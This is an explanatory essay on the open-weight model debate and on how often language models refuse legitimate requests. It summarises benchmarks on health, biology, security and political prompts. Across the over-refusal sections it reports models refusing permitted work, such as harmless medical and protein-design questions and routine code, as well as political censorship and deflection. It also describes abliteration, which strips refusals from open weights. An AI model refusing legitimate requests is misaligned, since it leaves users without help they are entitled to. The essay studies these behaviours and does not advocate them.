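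Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called in July for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks open weights pose particular safety problems and wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that China does not end up supplying the world.

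Few people openly call for a ban on open weights. Alexander looked for whoever was leading the campaign against them and found that "Nobody's admitted to it." Some Trump administration officials leaned towards a ban but had not asked for a full one, and most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral.

Alexander is neutral, although he doubts that open weights can last. He expects the first serious AI-assisted crime to bring a ban anyway, so he sees little point in using political influence to get one beforehand. He also thinks the closed models' lead of about six months gives the world some time to prepare. The main weakness in this reasoning, which he concedes, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that models could become extremely dangerous before a small attack alerts people to the risk. That possibility is the strongest reason to test before release instead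 of waiting for harm.

### Whether the position protects Anthropic's business

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open ones. At the time of Amodei's post, investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Donald Trump's AI adviser, suggested that it was lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* reports that Sacks told the industry to watch Anthropic "like a hawk". Mark Zuckerberg warned of "regulatory capture", though Meta has its own open-weight models to protect. Vishal Misra of Columbia University, who is less obviously a rival, says in Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* that the company frightens the public about these models, and that this fear gives it leverage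 to get favourable rules.

Amodei replied that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". The best evidence for his claim is that he opposes the ban, which would have helped Anthropic more directly than anything he supports. He has also called his own products dangerous, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, his warnings about Anthropic's models helped bring about the government's action against them in June.

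Still, his other proposals would hurt competitors, since limits on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese laboratories that publish the best open models. A first-person post from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, argues in response that the company has asked for stricter tests on frontier models than on those behind them, which helps challengers, including open-weight ones. This is convincing for a small developer far from the frontier, but less so for Moonshot, whose best model is only months behind the closed ones and would probably face the stricter tests.

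Two of the more careful critics think the industry's motives are mixed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the industry hold their safety views "very genuinely". He objects to letting the companies form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI at King's College London, sees both real concern and "commercial anxiety" in the calls to slow down, and finds the timing suspicious.

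The companies' interests don't match the list of signatures very closely. OpenAI signed the July letter, but The Decoder reports claims that it was still lobbying against open weights. Nvidia, which led support for the letter, stands to lose a large market if Amodei gets the chip controls he wants. These interests have no bearing on whether a published model could help someone make a pathogen, so who runs the tests matters more than why people are asking for them. Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. That would partly answer von Thun, provided the companies did not write its standards.

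### Where Amodei and the July letter agree

Amodei says he agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". Both sides oppose a ban, and both say governments should deal with improper distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures. Microsoft and the other signatories concede his main technical point, that developers lose control of a model after release.

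They still disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how long that work takes.

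Both sides also want rigorous evaluation, but at different times. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against "premature restrictions". Amodei wants models tested before release, because a developer who learns of a harm afterwards cannot take the weights back.

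## How often models refuse legitimate questions on sensitive topics

Safeguards that stop people trying to make weapons also block some legitimate requests, a problem called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about closing a computer program that a cautious model may reject because it contains the words "how to kill". Hartford and Voorhees propose uncensored models as the remedy. But most open-weight models are not uncensored, and in recent tests some of them refused harmless questions more often than closed models did.

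### How researchers measure over-refusal

The usual test uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the first test of this kind, has 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000 because its creators automated the process, rewriting harmful requests into similar-looking harmless ones and then using other models to remove any that were still harmful.

Researchers can identify refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or by having another language model read and label each reply. Searching for phrases takes less compute. OR-Bench's judge, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reuses, labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal.

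The method used to count refusals can change the measured rate a lot. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts from public tests to six closed models in August 2026 and counted refusals both by phrase matching and with a pair of judge models. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% with phrase matching and 20.9% with the judge models, because it often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. Claude Opus 5's rate was 7.0% with phrase matching and 11.5% with the judge models, because it declines in a more conversational style that the phrase list misses.

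Researchers need to test models on harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts. A well-tuned model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones.

### Refusals of health questions

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) applied this method to medicine. The researchers collected 2,306 harmful health requests from existing datasets and sorted them into seven categories: biological and chemical harm, drug misuse, invasions of medical privacy, false medical claims, psychological manipulation, self-harm, and advice that ought to come from a professional. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that seldom refuses, rewrote these as 39,886 prompts meant to be harmless. Seven moderation models then voted on each prompt, and the researchers kept the 31,920 that at least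 four judged harmless.

The study tested 30 models on the prompts and used phrase matching to find refusals. The table gives results for the hard subset, about 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the models had refused.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Open | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 66.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | Open | 54.5% |
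| Gemma 3 12B | Google | Open | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Closed | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | Open | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | Open | 0.2% |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 0.1% |

Openness tells us almost nothing here. The eleven open-weight general models refused 47% of the hard prompts on average, and the twelve closed ones refused 44%. (These averages leave out the medical models, and two Mistral models that the paper lists as closed in one place and open in another.)

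A model's developer is a much better guide to its refusal rate than whether its weights are open. Google's two closed and two open models all had rates between 46.9% and 51.0%. Alibaba's six Qwen models all refused less often than any other developer's general models. The highest Qwen rate was 36.2%, while the lowest among the others was 41.4%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rates can still vary widely within one developer's models, since Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-Next are both open and refused 32.7% and 0.2%, respectively.

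Models also differ in which topics they refuse, which a single refusal rate for "health" doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 83% of the prompts on biological and chemical harm and 37% of those on self-harm, while GPT-4.1 refused 31% and 39%, respectively.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often models would refuse a patient's question. The hard subset contains only prompts that at least ten of the 30 models refused, so the average refusal rate, which was 42%, had to be at least a third. Seven of the 30 models were OpenAI's, so a prompt that all seven refused needed only three more refusals to enter the subset. That probably inflates OpenAI's figures relative to other developers'. Phrase matching might also inflate them if other OpenAI models, like GPT-5 mini, tend to apologise and then answer.

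I'd worry more about whether the prompts are harmless.

Kimi K2 was told to rewrite prompts without any language that might set off content moderation while retaining "the original prompt intention", which was harmful. One of the resulting prompts asks for a way of reinterpreting the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about pigmented moles. Fifteen models refused it. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an ambiguous case in which cautious models put safety first, but it reads to me like a request to fake a diagnosis. Human annotators checked how the harmful originals had been sorted, but nobody checked the rewritten prompts by hand. xAI's Grok-4 later labelled the intent behind the hard prompts, using categories that included "malicious" as well as "benign".

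The prompts are also worded differently from how a person worried about their medication would write. Kimi K2 had to write in the style of scientific research and use metaphor where a request was too sensitive. For example, twenty-one models refused a convoluted question about how a breathing specialist's claims shape public understanding of climate.

Models that refused less often did not always give more useful answers. Grok-4 also judged whether each reply was safe and at least partly answered the question. About 70% of Qwen-Max's replies to the hard prompts met both criteria. Meditron-7B, a small open medical model, refused only 6.9% of these prompts, but fewer than 10% of its replies met both criteria. The newest GPT models refused the harmful originals most often. Qwen-Max and Qwen3-Next almost never refused a harmless prompt, but they also refused fewer harmful ones than the GPT, Gemini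 and Llama models did.

### Whether refusing harmful requests means refusing harmless ones

That last result fits an older finding from OR-Bench, which ranked 32 models by how many harmful prompts they refused and by how many harmless ones. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.878, where 1 would mean that they matched exactly. This suggests that developers struggled to make models refuse more harmful prompts without also making them refuse more harmless ones.

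The link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is weaker in newer models. In Jordan's August 2026 tests, the six closed models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so that test hardly separates them any more. Developers have had years to train against the published prompts, which might explain part of the improvement. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash refused 7.0% of the harmless prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 32.8%, but their refusal rates on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, were nearly equal, at 94.9% and 97.8%.

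*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests refusals in biology with 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The three prompts in a set give the same task with different targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. The benchmark also includes 15 requests with openly harmful aims that any model should refuse. In May 2026, the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models.

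| Model | Weights | Harmless prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.0% | 1.3% |

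Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3 Super are exceptions to the OR-Bench pattern, since they refused most of the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. DeepSeek V3.2 and Nova Pro did just as well on harmless requests, but only because they refused almost no requests of either kind. Open-weight models again appear at both ends of the table.

Grok's result is the most convincing of the three because Grok also refused 81.7% of the riskiest prompts in the main test, which had no openly harmful aim. Gemini refused 17.0% of those prompts and Nemotron 6.8%. Biologists disagree about whether a scientist with a legitimate purpose should get help with such work, so it is unclear whether the lower refusal rates count against Gemini and Nemotron.

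Weidener and colleagues found no effect of the developer's country on refusals, although they tested too few models to detect a moderate one. After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Refusal rates can also change between versions of a model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about 33% of the harmless prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. The earlier versions had already refused all of the riskiest prompts, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them.

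These figures may not apply to other biological work. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (August 2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5, three GPT-5.6 models and Kimi K3 each refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. Anthropic and Moonshot may have made their models less likely to refuse since May, or the requests may have looked less alarming.

### Refusals that come from a filter

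Some of these refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model, and Jordan counted the two separately. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts and the model declined another 790. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts and Opus 5 itself declined 6.2%. The other five models had far fewer filter blocks, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none at the input stage.

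A benchmark that sends prompts to a company's service measures the whole service, including any filter that a downloaded copy would lack. Weidener and colleagues say that their Anthropic result describes Anthropic's service, since 99.8% of its refusals gave the same safety-policy reason and probably came from a few standard templates. Kimi K2.6's 91.5% is also hard to interpret, because the researchers reached every model through a hosted service and a downloaded copy might refuse less.

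Filters for computer security can be just as indiscriminate. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well 20 models simulate an environment in text, all 3,696 provider refusals came from four Claude models, and almost all the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%, so Anthropic seems to have narrowed the restriction without fixing it.

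Models that run locally also refuse legitimate questions. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) covers small models that an organisation can run on its own machines, which is attractive to courts and lawyers with confidential files. The models refused more harmless questions when the prompt set the request in a criminal-law context. A separate study of security work found that models also refused more often when users said they had authorisation.

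### Where models disagree

All of these tests require someone to judge which requests deserve an answer. This judgment is easy for a question about closing a program and much harder for a short story in which teenagers enjoy shoplifting.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which models disagree. They took pairs of values, such as responsible creativity and moral instruction, and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two. Twelve closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

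On the requests that divided the models most, OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals far more often than the others, while Claude models tended to give reasons. Some refusals were mistakes. Claude 4 Opus, which had a filter for biological risks, refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology that Claude 4 Sonnet accepted. Several larger models refused to write code using the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust, which is a routine tool despite its name, while smaller versions treated the request as harmless.

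Many other cases have no agreed answer. Three models checked replies from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's published rules. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. In one disputed case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis. The OpenAI model declined out of respect for the history. Gemini judged the refusal acceptable, while Claude judged that the family could do what it liked with its own story. Whether the reply counts as an over-refusal depends on which judgment one accepts.

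### Refusals on political topics

Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 such questions, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

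Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models aren't just worse at answering questions in general. Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese content rules are responsible, but comparing finished models can't prove it.

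A later experiment isolates the political element better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, each in three versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The percentages are refusal rates in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
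|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi K2.6 gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it.

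The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so this pattern is not unique to Chinese models. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and the difference between the two countries' models could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that Chinese models' refusals are more political overall.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often deflected instead of refusing, either by steering users towards official channels or by hedging so heavily that the answer was useless. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only outright refusals misses much of the restriction.

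Western models also avoid some political topics, though usually to a lesser degree. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or selective omissions across the models, mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's own country. Similarly, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's refusals centred on American politicians, most often Joe Biden, while DeepSeek's centred on subjects sensitive in China. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), both DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from Meta, refused political material that showed almost no malicious intent.

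More recent models still differ widely. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often 19 models help with political claims, including criticisms of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of those critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with fewer of the harmless requests (70%) but more of those critical of China (83%).

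Whether a Chinese open-weight model answers a question can depend as much on the host as on the model. Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in that test before Kimi K3 could reply. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 on Moonshot's service refused 20 questions about company reports, all of which the same model answered on another host. Eight of the questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned drinks company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping, but six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing political.

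Running a model on a different host does not remove behavior that its developer trained into the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English on a ten-point test about the status of Taiwan. The Chinese government's position appeared in the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, which a filter in front of the model could not cause. But because R1's weights are public, outside groups have retrained it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes altered versions that answer the suppressed questions and keep most of R1's ability in other subjects.

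## Whether an unrestricted answer is a better answer

A model that seldom refuses can still answer badly, as Meditron-7B did in the health tests. The choice between a restricted and an unrestricted model therefore depends on how often each one answers and how good its answers are. Closed models tend to give better answers, but enough refusals can cancel that advantage.

### Open and closed models on real security questions

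In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (June 2026), Kim, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the two kinds of model on real questions people had asked a chatbot. They searched WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations, and found 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy. From these they chose 270 in which the user wanted advice, such as how to keep WhatsApp private or whether a smartphone can detect a hidden camera.

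Five models answered every question ten times. For each question, two AI models drafted checklists of what a good reply should contain, and two researchers merged the drafts into one. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the replies from 1 to 10 against the checklists, and the researchers averaged the three judges' scores.

| Model | Weights | Mean score | Questions averaging 7 or more | Questions answered consistently |
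|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Closed | 8.67 | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 8.52 | 94% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 8.47 | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 (Qwen3-Next) | Open | 7.90 | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 6.71 | 47% | 97% |

A score of 7 or 8 means "good but improvable". Factual mistakes were the most common reason for very low scores. Llama 4's answers included the false claim that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically, and confused "dox" (to publish someone's private details) with the antibiotic doxycycline. Llama 4 was also the most consistent of the five models, so repeating a question would seldom have exposed an error.

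The comparison favours the closed models. Kim and colleagues chose open models that would run on four Nvidia H100 chips, which ruled out the largest ones, so the results provide little evidence about the best open-weight models of the time and none about Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, which came out later. The closed models also had web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on by default. Web search helps a lot with a question about what Google Workspace does, and anyone running an open model can connect it to a search tool. Some of the gap therefore comes from the service around the model rather than the weights.

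All three judges were closed models, and GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their highest average score to their own replies. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because every judge scored both open models below all three closed ones. Qwen 3 trailed GPT 5.5 by 0.67 to 0.86 points, depending on the judge. All three judges might still be biased toward the way closed models write.

The checklists also gave credit for some refusals. One user wanted to hide a small computer holding passwords and records of online activity in case the police raided the house. The checklist rewarded refusing to help hide it and then explaining which storage devices last longest. Another user asked how to unblock websites on a school Chromebook. Llama 4 lost marks on requests like this for explaining how to get round the restriction, though the judges disagreed about how often it did so (GPT 5.5 counted five runs in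 ten, Gemini three and Claude one). The student would presumably have preferred the replies that lost marks.

Kim and colleagues also left out conversations that WildChat had flagged as toxic, which probably removed many of the questions a restricted model would refuse. They accessed the closed models through the companies' programming interfaces, but Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that the web versions of major commercial models consistently apply stricter moderation. People using the web versions may therefore get more refusals than these scores reflect.

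### How many refusals cancel out a better answer

Suppose that a refusal is worth nothing to the user. A model's usefulness is then the share of questions it answers multiplied by the quality of its answers:

usefulness = (1 − refusal rate) × quality

Subtracting 1 from each of the mean scores above and dividing by 9 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT 5.5 gets 0.85, Qwen 3 gets 0.77 and Llama 4 gets 0.63. If the other two models never refuse, GPT 5.5 falls behind Qwen 3 once it refuses about 10% of questions, and behind Llama 4 once it refuses about 26%.

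This calculation is only an illustration, because the scores already include any refusals in the test and applying a refusal rate counts them twice. A wrong answer can also be worse than none. An office manager who believes a wrong answer from Llama 4 about Google Workspace may leave former employees' accounts open for years. After a refusal, the manager would probably look up the answer.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. In the second row of the table below, a question counts as well answered if the model's average score on it was at least 7, and the rest count for nothing. In the third row, a question with an average score below 7 counts as doing half as much harm as a well-answered one does good.

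| Assumption | GPT 5.5 falls behind Qwen 3 when it refuses | GPT 5.5 falls behind Llama 4 when it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness follows the mean score | 10% | 26% |
| Only scores of 7 or more count | 21% | 52% |
| Lower scores do some harm | 32% | 79% |

Whether Llama 4 is better than a model that refuses everything depends on how much harm its poor answers do. If a poor answer did as much harm as a good one did good, Llama 4 would be slightly worse, because more than half of its averages fall below 7. That assumption is too harsh, since some of those replies were only "fair with issues". The harm also depends on the question, and a wrong answer about mixing medicines does far more than one about a film.

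Whether closed models refuse often enough to reach these thresholds depends mainly on the subject. In Jordan's tests, closed models refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, far below every threshold in the table. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of harmless protein-design requests, above five of the six thresholds. This doesn't show that Llama 4 would be more useful to a biologist, because the quality scores come from security questions and a weaker model could be much further behind on protein design.

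Open models can also refuse to answer. In the health tests, Qwen3-Next never refused, but Llama 4 Scout sometimes did.

People can also use both models, asking GPT 5.5 first and turning to Qwen 3 only after a refusal. If GPT 5.5 refuses 10% of the time, the pair scores 0.84 on the scale used above, compared with 0.77 for each model alone. For people who do this, an unrestricted model is valuable mostly as a fallback. The approach doesn't work for hidden refusals, because the user doesn't know to ask again, and it gives up the privacy of keeping every question on one's own machine.

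### Whether removing refusals makes a model less accurate

Qwen 3 and Llama 4 are ordinary open-weight models, and Kim and colleagues did not test uncensored versions. Altering a model so that it stops refusing can also affect its other abilities.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports scores for four reasoning models before and after such a change, on competition mathematics, PhD-level science questions and general reasoning puzzles. The altered models did worse in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. None of these tasks is harmful, so a change that affected only refusals would have left the scores unchanged.

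By the formula above, an altered model that never refuses but whose answers are worth 20% less is more useful than the original only where the original refuses more than 20% of questions. A novelist whose every chapter sets off a refusal could easily be better off with the altered version, while someone who mostly wants help with spreadsheets would be worse off. The loss varies by model, though, and the retrained versions of DeepSeek R1 mentioned earlier kept most of the original's ability.

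Altering a model can also change its judgement in ways that an accuracy test would miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with versions that had undergone abliteration, a common way of making an open-weight model stop refusing. In each of 18 weeks, all four models guessed whether the share prices of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week, producing 21,600 guesses in total. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of abliteration.

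The altered models guessed "up" more often on identical evidence, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own guesses, with Qwen's rate falling from about 3.5 per hundred words to 1.3. Qwen's stated numerical confidence rose clearly, while Gemma's fell very slightly. Both still followed instructions about as well as before, with one modest exception for Gemma.

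None of the four versions could predict share prices, which is close to impossible over a week, so the experiment can't show whether the altered models had become less accurate. The result on uncertainty words is weaker than the one on optimism because Fafuła compiled the word list after collecting the data. Both altered models came from the same maker, and another maker's versions might behave differently. If altered models also express less doubt on other subjects, that would matter to people seeking advice. Readers often use words like "probably" to tell a guess from an established fact, so an answer without them can mislead even if it is no less accurate.

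There is the least evidence on the subjects where people are most likely to want an uncensored model. Kim and colleagues tested security and privacy, Fafuła tested share prices, and the 2025 comparison used standard reasoning benchmarks. None of them compared an uncensored model with a current closed one on health, drugs, sex or law. In a useful test, both models would answer real questions on those subjects, doctors or lawyers would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and dangerous mistakes would be counted separately from unhelpful replies.

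### How users rate refusals

The break-even calculation gives a refusal no value, and people who compare replies side by side come close to agreeing. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better reply or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those in which the model said it lacked the ability or information.

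| Type of reply | Wins overall | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Answers that come with a warning do much better than refusals. Their overall win rate of 38% is inflated because some of them were compared with refusals. Among refusals, longer ones and those that engaged with the user's request won more often.

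Users were only slightly more forgiving when a refusal was clearly justified. Ethical refusals won 11% of contests when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as sensitive and 7% when it didn't. About 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal were not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool is a rough guide to harm, but this suggests that many of these refusals were unnecessary.

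*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models still refuse mainly on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal that Arena users liked least. Models gave an ethical reason in about 70% of the refusals in the paper, gave no reason in 23%, and cited a policy in only 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals. An ethical reason implies that the user has asked for something wrong, which may be part of why people dislike it.

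Arena votes measure what people prefer, and people can't always tell when an answer is wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) studies a model that declines because it doesn't know the answer. Users could prefer a wrong answer to that kind of refusal, and seeing a model decline some questions did not lead them to consider its other answers more accurate. A developer that trains its models on such preferences may reward confident mistakes. User ratings are therefore decent evidence that refusals annoy people, but poor evidence that the unrestricted answer was correct.

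Users' behavior after a refusal is less uniform than their votes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how much a refusal reduces the chance that the user sends another message. Because a language model's replies are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and Kireyev compared such cases in two public collections of conversations. A refusal cut the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and data source that had enough conversations for a precise estimate, and had no clear effect in the other six.

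The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Two later versions dropped 13.4 and then 9.8 points. GPT-4o dropped 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 among a group selected for riskier prompts. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, most users who replied to a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

A simple comparison would have exaggerated the harm, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For Koala, an older open-weight model, the raw difference was 21 points, but the adjusted difference was 3 and could have been due to chance. Kireyev's figures come mostly from older models and from websites popular with enthusiasts. Sending another message is also an ambiguous sign, since people may stop because they got what they came for or because they gave up.

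These reactions affect competition between models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same Arena website to model how people choose. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. They argue that if a government required every model to apply the same moderation rules, the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models. Their argument applies the break-even calculation to a whole market, but the health and biology tests showed that the difference in refusal rates it assumes has since become less dependable.

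### Safe completion

A model can also give as much help as is safe and leave out the dangerous part. OpenAI calls this safe completion and used it to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasons with a question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had ordinary refusal training, gave a full technical answer when the question read like a physics exercise. It refused outright when asked for the same information in blunter words, because it was reacting to the apparent intent, although the danger lay in the content of the answer.

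Safe-completion training rewards the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one score, *s*, measures how well a reply complies with the safety policy, and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = *h* × *s*

A detailed but dangerous answer gets no reward because *s* is 0, and a curt refusal gets little because *h* is low. When a full answer would break the policy, the model gets the most reward by explaining why it can't give one and offering something useful instead. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the firework question, but it pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for the manufacturer.

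Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. On a four-point scale, its safe replies were slightly more helpful on legitimate and ambiguous prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the marking scheme, which automatically gives a flat refusal the lowest mark but gives a refusal with some safety advice a higher one.

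Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illegal or harmful activity. They judged the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The difference between GPT-5 and o3 was slightly larger, but those models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

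OpenAI was testing its own method, and outside researchers would need to repeat the work on other models. Later research with a related aim includes *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps a model's refusals but adds explanations and suggests alternatives.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that people prefer partial help to a flat refusal. In the study, 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. Giving general information without the actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Participants' reasons for asking made almost no difference. Explaining a refusal helped somewhat, but participants still rated explained refusals clearly below full answers.

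Partial answers also raise the break-even point. If GPT 5.5 gave partial answers worth 0.5 on the earlier scale instead of refusing, it could do so on about 24% of questions before falling behind Qwen 3, compared with 10% for refusals. Against Llama 4, the limit would rise from 26% to 62%. The value of 0.5 is a guess, and the true value may be close to zero for requests where only a complete answer is useful.

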